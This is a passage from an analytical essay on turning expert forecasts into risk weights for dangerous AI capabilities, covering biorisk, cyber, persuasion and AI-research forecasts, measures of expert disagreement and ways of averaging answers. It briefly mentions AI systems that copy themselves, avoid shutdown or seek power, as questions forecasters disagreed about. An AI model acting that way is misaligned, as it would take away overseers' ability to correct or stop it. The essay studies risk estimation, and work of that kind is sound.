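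One of the experts raised much the same problem during the study. The example was a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so that they miss out on transplants and die waiting. The question was whether to count all of those deaths as harm, or only the number beyond what the most plausible alternative would have caused. A risk weight should be based on that excess. But experts in the Delphi were asked how likely each level of harm was "from" a given risk, which leaves the reader to decide what alternative to compare it with.

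LEAP's panel partly answers Grilo, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked it about both AI-related catastrophes and catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 10% for AI-related catastrophes and 15% for all catastrophes, which leaves 5% for other causes. Assuming slow progress, the AI-related risk was 2%, and the experts typically attributed about 30% of the total to AI. That implies a total of roughly 7%, again with about 5% for other causes, though this is approximate because medians don't divide exactly. The total was therefore about twice as high with rapid progress, while the risk from other causes stayed about the same. This suggests that the experts weren't merely relabelling old dangers as AI dangers, which would have lowered the risk from other causes and left the total unchanged.

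Some of them argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, which is close to what Grilo suspected. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate and substantial. A larger share for AI can therefore reflect a broader idea of what counts as AI-related as well as greater fear of AI.

### Biological assistance

In the biorisk survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, respondents directly estimated how much difference a capability makes. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Most had doctorates, and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. They considered thirteen scenarios,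 each with a particular AI capability.

The experts' median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under a scenario in which AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a troubleshooting exam. The Forecasting Research Institute says the generalists' results were similar.

These two figures are consistent only if the experts thought the capability was unlikely to arrive so soon. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability must give the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% already accounts for the whole 0.3%.

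OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the thirteen conditions, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats. Taken literally, the experts' answers now implied a yearly risk of about 1.5%.

Yet when Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters, some months after o3's result, about the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, the median was still 0.3%. The panels were different, and the later question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, so the comparison is rough. Still, a fivefold increase should have been visible. The earlier experts may have assumed that a system with such a score would have much stronger practical abilities than o3 turned out to have. If so, most of the 1.2 percentage points they added to the risk reflect those assumed abilities rather than the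 test score itself.

The two panels' estimates are much closer when the condition describes what people can do with AI. The earlier survey's median was 1.25% if half of non-experts could use AI to make influenza virus, and the later study's was 1.3% if half of the novices using AI succeeded in a repeat of the laboratory trial. The tasks weren't identical and the similarity may be luck, but it supports defining levels by real-world ability instead of test scores.

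The survey's safeguards were also more specific than the Delphi's. They included anti-jailbreaking measures, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and a requirement that the most advanced models stay proprietary, so that nobody outside the company could download and alter them. In the influenza scenario, these safeguards cut the risk by about two-thirds. In the Delphi, unspecified efforts cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by a little over 40%. Some of the difference may come from the subject, since a bioweapon requires materials that suppliers can refuse to sell, whereas an attacker who has malware needs little else. But people also believe more readily in a measure that has been described to them. The survey suggests that, in a combined score, the same biology result should count for more in a model that anyone can download than in one behind a company's safeguards.

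### Cyber offence and persuasion

None of these three is a comparable survey for cyber offence. The closest is LEAP's forecast of financial losses from cyber-enabled crime, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of such losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The panel forecast future losses under a slow and a rapid scenario for AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

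| Median expert's forecast of yearly losses | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

With rapid progress, the experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses in 2031 would reach $93 billion or more.

Weights can be calculated from differences such as the $24 billion gap in 2031, but every capability improves in the rapid scenario, not just cyber offence. Many panellists expected deception to drive future losses, through deepfakes, automated selection of victims and messages tailored to each victim. Attributing the whole $24 billion to a model's skill at finding software flaws would therefore count a good deal of harm caused by persuasion as harm caused by cyber offence.

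Crime statistics are also weak evidence about catastrophes, because they add up many small losses. If the forecasts rise in straight lines between the years in the table, losses from 2026 to 2030 total about $170 billion with slow progress and $240 billion with rapid progress. If an expert adds up losses, as the one quoted above seems to have done, AI would need to account for only about 60% of the slow-progress total to pass the Delphi's $100 billion threshold without any disaster. The experts who required the losses to come from a single event were applying a much stricter test.

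LEAP asked about single AI-driven events, with a low threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the general public 35%. Panellists most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon were less common answers.

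This list would put cyber offence near the top of a ranking of capabilities and biological assistance near the bottom, but the order could easily be different at a threshold of a million deaths. The threshold here was 50, which a single train crash or hospital power failure could reach. Infrastructure errors are also prominent in the list, and they are hard to reflect in capability scores. An AI system that misreads a sensor in a power station causes harm through unreliability, which a test of dangerous skills doesn't measure. A more capable system might make fewer such errors, although operators would probably also trust it with more.

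Persuasion is the hardest capability to find in these results. The Delphi includes it in "dangerous capabilities", but it also underlies the separate categories for disinformation and fraud. Some of its harm may involve neither deaths nor direct financial losses. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Panellists who expected such changes argued that rapid progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression. The Delphi's severity scale covers this kind of harm, but a threshold set in deaths and dollars would exclude it and so give persuasion a lower weight.

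### AI research

None of the three studies gives AI research a risk figure of its own. The Delphi includes it in "dangerous capabilities", the biorisk survey wasn't concerned with it, and LEAP's Wave 9 varied only the speed of AI progress as a whole. That still allows a rough estimate, because speeding up progress is the main way in which skill at AI research would do harm. These are the median expert's forecasts of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity:

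| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. The increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, though from a very small base. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the resulting disasters would kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures first.

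If $q$ is the probability of rapid progress, and slow progress is the only alternative, a system that raises $q$ by $\Delta q$ through its contribution to AI research adds

$$\Delta R = \Delta q \,\left(R_{\text{rapid}} - R_{\text{slow}}\right)$$

to the risk of catastrophe. A system that raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50% would add 0.3 × 8, or 2.4 percentage points, to the risk by 2100. The increase would be 1.2 points by 2050 and about 0.3 by 2030.

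The formula splits a vague question into two smaller ones, but experts still have to estimate $\Delta q$, and the 30-point figure is invented. Progress could also fall between slow and rapid. The larger worry is that panellists may have assumed a world with rapid progress would differ in other ways, perhaps with fiercer competition and less caution. A system that sped up research without causing those changes would then add less risk than the formula implies. Even so, asking a panel how much a given AI system would change the chance of rapid progress seems more promising than asking how dangerous AI research is, and part of the answer would be known by 2030.

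### Putting the figures together

To get weights for several capabilities from these studies, an analyst would have to combine their numbers. The biorisk survey found that AI matching the virologists adds 1.2 percentage points to the risk, and the calculation above gives the same increase for AI research by 2050. These figures seem to support giving the two capabilities equal weight.

But the biology figure covers a single year and epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, while the AI research figure covers about 25 years and catastrophes with at least about 800 million deaths. Counting only the minimum number of deaths in each, biological assistance adds 1,200 expected deaths a year and AI research adds about 380,000, which gives biology a weight of 0.003. If the additional epidemics killed 10 million people on average, biology would add 120,000 deaths a year and its weight would be 0.24.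 Forecasts of whether an epidemic will pass 100,000 deaths don't show which weight is closer to the truth. The AI research figure has the same limitation, because the catastrophes it covers could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it.

Subtracting one study's figure from another's is no better a way to isolate the risk from cyber offence, because the studies cover different events. The Delphi puts the risk from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%. The biorisk survey's yearly epidemic risk of 1.5% comes to about 7% over five years, and subtracting that would leave 14% for cyberattacks and other weapons. But the 7% includes epidemics too small to count as catastrophic in the Delphi, and attacks by people who used no AI. The 21% includes financial losses and the destruction of democratic rights, which the biorisk survey left out.

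The panels' probabilities for similar events can look contradictory. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance of a harm event by 2050 and, if one happens at all, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. That makes about 16% by 2031 for an AI-driven event from any source that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. The Delphi's experts gave 21% by September 2030 to weapons and cyberattacks alone, with a death threshold of one million. Any event that kills a million people also kills 50, so the larger disaster can't be more likely. The Delphi counted intangible harms, added up losses over five years and used averages instead of medians, and each of these choices could explain part of the discrepancy. Its selection of experts could also contribute, since it recruited specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered.

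Both studies set the financial threshold at $100 billion, but they weigh deaths differently. LEAP's harm event equates one death with $2 billion, while the Delphi equates it with $100,000. A cyberattack that destroys $100 billion and kills nobody is therefore borderline in both studies, but an accident that kills 60 people qualifies in LEAP and falls four orders of magnitude short of the Delphi's threshold.

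Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that earlier forecasting tournaments gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for around 800 million deaths rather than one million. They also consider their panel's judgments consistent with estimates on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That may be precise enough to judge whether a risk is tolerable, since a 2% chance of a million deaths would still be alarming, but it is far too imprecise for setting weights. If two capabilities deserve equal weight and an analyst takes the figure for one of them from a study whose estimates are ten times too high, the weights come out as 0.91 and 0.09.

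No fixed factor can convert between these thresholds, because the ratio between the chance of 100,000 deaths and the chance of a million is a matter of judgment and probably differs between epidemics and cyberattacks. Comparing the capabilities would require one panel to assess them all at the same threshold and over the same period. None of the three studies did that, and none had its experts weight the tests in an evaluation suite. The biorisk survey comes closest in form because it specified the capabilities, a baseline and particular safeguards. Extending it to cyber offence, persuasion and AI research would require finding people who can judge all four fields or asking specialists to answer outside their own.

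## How far experts disagree, and why

Experts on the same panel will disagree even when they answer the same questions about every capability. The organisers need to know how large the disagreements are, whether they change the weights, and what could reduce them.

### Measuring the spread

The usual measure of disagreement is the interquartile range, the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the sorted list. It suits weights, which all lie between 0 and 1, but it understates disagreement about small probabilities. If the middle half of a panel's estimates for a rare event runs from 0.001% to 0.1%, the interquartile range is only about 0.1 percentage points, although the upper figure is 100 times the lower. A range from 40% to 50% is about 100 times as wide, but its upper figure is only 1.25 times the lower.

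For small probabilities it is better to count orders of magnitude, meaning the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. The spread is then 2 for the rare event and 0.1 for the common one. Ratios fail near certainty, because 90% and 99.9% look almost alike even though they leave a 10% and a 0.1% chance of escape. Log-odds work at both ends:

$$\ell(p) = \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The base-10 log-odds of 90% and 99.9% are 0.95 and 3.00, about 2 apart. When two probabilities are both below a few per cent, the difference in their log-odds is nearly the same as the number of orders of magnitude between them. Both measures are undefined for an answer of exactly zero, so organisers should ask anyone who gives it for the smallest figure they would defend.

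Kendall's W measures agreement about order. Suppose $m$ experts each rank $n$ capabilities, and the organisers add up the ranks that each capability receives. If $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average, then

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

W is 1 when everyone gives the same order and 0 when all the totals are equal. Here is an invented panel, with rank 1 for the most dangerous capability:

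| | Biological assistance | Cyber offence | AI research | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so the differences from it are −3.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 4.5, and their squares add up to 35. W is therefore (12 × 35)/(9 × 60), or 0.78. Three people ranking at random would reach 0.78 or more about once in 19 tries, so even a value this high could be due to chance.

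W also does not reflect the sizes of the weights. Experts who all put biology first can give it anything from 0.3 to 0.9 and still have a W of 1. Experts who give all four capabilities nearly equal weights may rank them in different orders and have a W near 0, although their weights hardly differ. W is most useful alongside the interquartile range of each weight.

### Level and weights

A panellist who is more worried than her colleagues about every danger alike still gives the same weights as they do, but agreeing on the total harm doesn't guarantee agreement on the weights. In this invented example, each expert states the expected deaths a year that two capabilities would add:

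| | Biological assistance | Cyber offence | Total | Weight of biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 60,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 | 0.6 |
| Cleo | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.1 |

Ana and Ben would probably disagree strongly about whether AI is dangerous, but a combined score doesn't depend on which of them is right. Ana and Cleo agree on the total risk but would rank AI systems quite differently.

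An organiser can separate the two kinds of disagreement by taking logarithms. If $\Delta_{ei}$ is the harm that expert $e$ attributes to capability $i$, then

$$\log_{10} \Delta_{ei} = a_e + r_{ei}$$

where $a_e$ is the average of that expert's logarithms and $r_{ei}$ is what remains. The spread of $a$ across the panel is disagreement about level. The weights depend only on $r$. For biology, $r$ is 0.09 for both Ana and Ben and −0.48 for Cleo, while $a$ is 2.7 for Ana, 4.7 for Ben and 2.5 for Cleo.

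### The gap in the XPT

The 2022 tournament provides the best-known figures on expert disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Ratio | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
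| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 8 |

Catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The gap between the two groups in the table grows over time in percentage points but shrinks as a ratio, so the groups could fairly be described as either diverging or converging over the long run.

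Much of the disagreement was about the overall level of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons. The extinction forecasts for 2100 show the extent of this pattern. The figures for pathogens are from Williams, and the nuclear specialists' figure is from a reader's comment beneath the announcement. The shares are calculated from the medians.

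| | Superforecasters | Specialists in each field | Ratio | Share, superforecasters | Share, specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Pathogens | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

If the list included only AI and nuclear war, both groups would give AI a share of 0.84, even though their estimates of the level of risk differ seven- or eightfold. The groups no longer agree once pathogens are added. The specialists' figure for pathogens comes from only seven people, and each specialist group judged its own field. The estimates also cover dangers rather than capabilities.

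In a table published by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI is about 5 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by the superforecasters' estimates, and 100 times as likely by those of the philosopher Toby Ord. The institute nevertheless writes that they agree on a ratio of roughly ten. Ord's estimates run to 2120 and cover some disasters short of extinction.

The gap remained after the tournament's four months of argument. When the organisers asked a few forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their earlier views, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI had overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

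The format may be partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, wrote in a blog post quoted by Astral Codex Ten that the arguments were spread too thinly over 59 questions and that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the question in the meantime. According to a comment on the announcement, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

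The gap between experts and superforecasters was smaller among those who were good at predicting other participants' forecasts. In the top fifth of each group on that measure, the median forecast for the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3% for experts and 1.82% for superforecasters. Perhaps people who understand opposing views end up closer to them, but only five experts were in that top fifth.

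### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, in which people who disagreed strongly worked together to find out why. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31.

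At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25%. At the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Nearly all of the change in percentage points was on the worried side, but each median changed by a fifth of its starting value, which reduced the ratio between them from 250 to about 170. Many participants said the arguments weren't the reason their estimates had changed.

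Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement, because the organisers found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the worried group's first point, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right.

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, which are questions answerable by 2030 whose answers would change their views the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the median pair of participants, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

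A hypothetical example shows why a good crux can achieve so little. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% gives a 10% chance that testers will find such abilities. She would raise her estimate to 1% if they do, so to be consistent she must lower it to about 0.02% if they don't. Her worried colleague puts the risk at 20%, gives the finding a 50% chance, and would move to 24% or 16%. If testers find the abilities, the gap between the two estimates widens from about 20 percentage points to 23, even though the sceptic's estimate has risen eightfold. If they don't, it narrows to 16. The ratio between the estimates moves the other way, falling from 167 to 24 after a positive finding and rising to about 720 after a negative one. Whether evidence brings the two sides closer therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio, and for risk weights the ratio is usually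 better.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. The sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Progress in many AI capabilities, which most benchmarks measure, didn't seem to be a strong crux for either group.

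Most of the gap came from what the two groups expected to happen after 2030. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median worried participant expected 2045 to be the year AI replaced humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

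When the organisers extended the period to a thousand years and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the medians were 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. The ratio between the groups' medians fell from more than 100 to about 1.3. The gap also narrowed over a longer period in the XPT's follow-up survey. Assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply arrives by 2070, AI experts put the probability of extinction at 6% by 2100 and 7% by 2200, while superforecasters put it at 1% and 3%.

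The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so members of an ordinary panel may well change their minds more easily. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars described adversarial collaborations in their own fields. About 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### Eleven reviewers of one model

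A group reviewing a single worked-out model agreed much more closely. The model, from *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), estimates the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. It has six parameters: how many people have a relevant background, what share of them could make a virus, what share could also carry out the attack without being stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. In the main AI scenario, a system enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make viruses as complex as influenza and helps plan the attack.

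Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The brackets hold 90% ranges.

| | Righetti | Reviewers' medians |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance, with the AI system | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, baseline | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
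| Expected deaths a year, with the AI system | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti's estimate implies that the AI system makes an epidemic about seven times as likely, and the reviewers' medians imply six times. Those multipliers are close for a subject like this, but the two sets of figures would still produce different weights. The added harm is 12,000 deaths a year on Righetti's figures and roughly 6,000 on the reviewers'. If all other capabilities together added 12,000 deaths a year, biological assistance would get a weight of 0.5 on Righetti's figures and 0.33 on the reviewers'.

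Each reviewer gave a low, middle and high figure, and the table shows the median of each. The range from 550 to 250,000 deaths therefore describes how unsure a typical reviewer was, not how much the reviewers disagreed. A wide pooled range can come from a group whose members largely agree but are very uncertain, or from one split into two confident camps.

The reviewers may also have anchored on Righetti's own figures, and a median of eleven answers can hide a split. The question specified an attacker, a capability and a one-year period, which made it far narrower than the one about human extinction.

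### Different readings of the question

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI risk debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, divides the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. These categories are a useful checklist for a panel organiser, although the list also needs to include world views, because they affect what a person will accept as evidence.

Disagreements over definitions are the easiest to fix. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. Someone asked how confident they are that a star will come up could reasonably answer 1/6, while another person with the same information might answer 4/6 if asked whether a star could come up. The split in the MIT Delphi over whether $100 billion of losses had to come from one disaster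 was probably also about definitions.

The format of the answer can matter even more than the wording. In a public survey that accompanied the XPT, people who gave the chance of extinction as odds produced estimates about one-millionth as high as those who gave a percentage. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement pointed this out, and an institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that it had probably influenced tournament participants less. An effect a thousand times smaller would still change estimates by a factor of 1,000.

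Organisers can settle such differences without further evidence about AI. They should have each expert describe the event they are imagining before giving a number, and ask for small probabilities both as a percentage and as "1 in N". If an expert's two answers don't match, organisers can ask which one the expert meant.

### Test scores and base rates

Experts who understand a question the same way may still draw different conclusions from the same test result, as the two groups in the malware pilot did. The XPT suggests that these differences in interpretation matter more than disagreement about the scores. Astral Codex Ten quotes the tournament report's finding that experts and superforecasters hardly differed in their forecasts of three AI benchmarks for 2030, even though the two groups expected very different amounts of danger.

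More evidence could settle much of the disagreement, but only if the organisers know which step the experts disagree about. Suppose that two experts use a model like Righetti's. One thinks that 4% of graduates could make a virus with AI help and that one in a million of those would try. The other thinks the figures are 2% and one in ten million. Their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 20. A factor of 2 comes from laboratory skill, which a trial can measure, and a factor of 10 from intent, which it can't. Even after a perfect trial, their estimates would still differ by a factor of 10. An organiser who asks about each step separately can direct research money to the steps where it would help, and can avoid promising that a laboratory study will end the disagreement.

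Forecasters can disagree about base rates, the frequencies of similar events in the past, even when they use the same historical record. Williams reports that XPT teams usually put the yearly chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at between 0.1% and 0.5%, depending on which centuries and epidemics they counted. Over the 78 years to 2100, those rates imply a chance of between about 8% and 32%. For bioweapons, the teams disagreed about whether to count only confirmed attacks or also attempts and suspected cases. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, which gave them a base rate of zero for most of the bioweapon questions.

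Historians can sometimes establish whether an attack took place, but not whether the fourteenth century is a good guide to the twenty-first. The organisers should therefore give the panel one list of incidents, with the rate each way of counting them gives, and ask the experts which rate they started from and how far they moved from it. Otherwise, an expert who starts from zero and adjusts upwards may appear to disagree with the others about AI when they actually disagree about what counts as an attack.

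### World views and values

The participants in the adversarial collaboration often traced their disagreement to ideas that had little to do with AI. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. The worried group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

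That last difference may not reflect temperament. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute summary argued that anyone predicting a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone predicting continuity can point to the record. Another reader replied that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. Both points seem right. The institute also found that one of the most informative cruxes for either group was whether their own peers would change their minds, so some of the disagreement is probably social.

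Evidence can gradually change a world view, but the estimated 5% from one of the best cruxes suggests that a panel that must report this year shouldn't wait for it. Further rounds of argument are unlikely to help either. The organisers should instead calculate each camp's weights separately. If the camps differ only in level, as Ana and Ben do, the organisers can use the combined score. If their weights differ too, readers need to see both sets.

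Evidence can't settle disagreements about values. Suppose two experts agree that biological assistance would add 9,000 expected deaths a year, and that persuasion would add 1,000 expected deaths and a 0.01% yearly chance of a lasting dictatorship. An expert who counts only deaths gives persuasion a weight of 0.1. One who considers the dictatorship as bad as 100 million deaths adds another 10,000 to persuasion's total and gives it a weight of 0.55. Because these weights differ only in the values behind them, a panel should estimate the chance of each kind of harm separately, and whoever will use the score should decide openly how many deaths a dictatorship counts as.

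## Combining the answers into weights

After the last round, the organisers must combine each expert's numbers into a single set of risk weights. They can average the answers, ask the group to agree on a figure, or give more influence to experts who did well on test questions. Different ways of averaging can produce very different weights when the events are rare.

### Three ways to average

Suppose that $n$ experts give the probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$. The mean is their sum divided by $n$. The median is the middle answer, or the midpoint of the two middle answers if $n$ is even. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 75% becomes 3. The analyst multiplies the experts' odds together, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back into a probability:

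$$p_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_e p_e, \qquad O = \left(\prod_e \frac{p_e}{1-p_e}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p_{\text{geo}} = \frac{O}{1+O}$$

The malware pilot ended with five answers for a system able to solve the hardest puzzle: 70%, 70% and 75% from group A, and 38% and 38% from group B. Their mean is 58.2% and their median is 70%. As odds, the answers are 2.33, 2.33, 3, 0.61 and 0.61, which multiply to about 6.14. The fifth root of that product is 1.44, so the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to a probability of 59.0%.

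The mean and the geometric mean fall between the two groups' answers, at a figure that none of the five experts gave. The median is group A's answer, because group A happened to have three of the five remaining members. If one of the experts who said 70% had dropped out too, the median would have fallen to 54%, the mean to 55.3% and the geometric mean to 56.0%. That departure would have cut the median uplift over the 25% baseline from 45 percentage points to 29, but the mean uplift only from 33 to 30.

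Analysts often prefer the median because a single extreme answer can't move it far. But when a panel splits into two camps of similar size, the median depends on which camp has one more member. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used the mean, and fitted a curve across the five puzzles that gave less influence to puzzles on which the experts disagreed more. Because discussion had brought the answers within each group closer together, an analyst could also treat each group as a single unit and average the two group means, 71.7% and 38%, to get 54.8%.

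### When one expert is far more worried

If all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, the mean and the geometric mean of odds seldom differ by more than about three percentage points. Estimates of catastrophic risk are much smaller and can span several orders of magnitude. For example, a hypothetical panel of five judges how much two equally severe capabilities add to the yearly risk. All five say 0.3% for capability A, but for capability B they say 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%.

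| Rule | Capability A | Capability B | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3% | 2.2% | 0.88 |
| Median | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.25 |

The argument for the mean is that a risk weight should represent expected harm. If the user of the score has no reason to trust one expert over another, each has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the overall risk from B is one-fifth of 10% plus one-fifth of 1% and so on, which is the mean. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, B adds about 22,000 expected deaths a year. The median would give 1,000, which ignores the one-in-five chance that the risk is 10%.

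Means for each capability also add up to the mean total, but medians may not add up to the median total. Suppose three experts each think that one capability adds 9,000 expected deaths and the other two add none, but each expert names a different capability. They all agree that the total is 9,000, yet the median for every capability is zero, so the medians can't be used to calculate weights. The means are 3,000 each, which add up to 9,000.

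The argument for using the median is that 90% of B's mean comes from one person. Without her answer, the mean falls to 0.28% and B's weight falls from 0.88 to 0.48. She may have misread the question, typed 10 instead of 0.1, or exaggerated to draw attention to her field, and in any of these cases B's weight would mostly reflect a bad answer. The median stays at 0.1% whether she answers 1% or 90%.

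The choice depends largely on what the spread represents. If the five answers come from competing accounts of the world, one of which is correct, the mean is right. But they could be noisy estimates of the same risk. If the true risk were 0.1% and the experts were off by factors of 100, 10, 1, 1/10 and 1/100, they would give these same answers, and the mean would be about 22 times the true risk.

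Even in that case, an analyst who saw only the answers wouldn't know that the true risk was 0.1%. For all the analyst knows, it could be several times higher or lower, and the higher possibilities add more to expected harm than the lower ones subtract. If the experts' errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a spread estimated from these answers, and the analyst has no other information, the expected risk is roughly 0.4%. B's weight would then be about 0.56. The median understates expected harm on both readings, although on the second the mean is further off than the median.

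The mean is therefore the better default for risk weights, as long as the organisers first ask any expert who gives an extreme answer to defend or revise it. They should also publish the weights the median would give, so readers can see how much the results depend on extreme answers.

### Odds and extremising

The geometric mean of odds gives almost the same result as the median in this example, but very low answers can change it a lot. If the lowest answer for B were 0.00001% instead of 0.001%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.04% and B's weight to 0.12, while the mean would hardly change. An answer of zero would make the result zero. This is a serious drawback for catastrophes, because one expert who is careless about the difference between "very unlikely" and "impossible" can override the rest of the panel.

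The main theoretical advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it treats new evidence consistently. Suppose two experts put a risk at 50% and 10%, and then both learn something that doubles the odds. The geometric mean of odds rises from 25% to 40%, whether the analyst pools the answers before or after the experts update. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters. Pooling first gives 30%, which the evidence raises to 46%, while updating first gives 67% and 18%, which average 42%.

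It also did well on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a logarithmic error score of 0.409, compared with 0.417 for the median and 0.438 for the mean (lower is better). Giving recent forecasts more influence improved all three scores by more than switching rules did. But these scores measure how accurate the pooled probability was across many everyday questions, while a risk weight depends on expected harm. A rule that is slightly more accurate on elections could still be the wrong one for a disaster that only one expert in five takes seriously.

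Extremising pushes a pooled forecast further from 50% by raising the pooled odds to a power $d$ greater than 1:

$$O' = O^{\,d}$$

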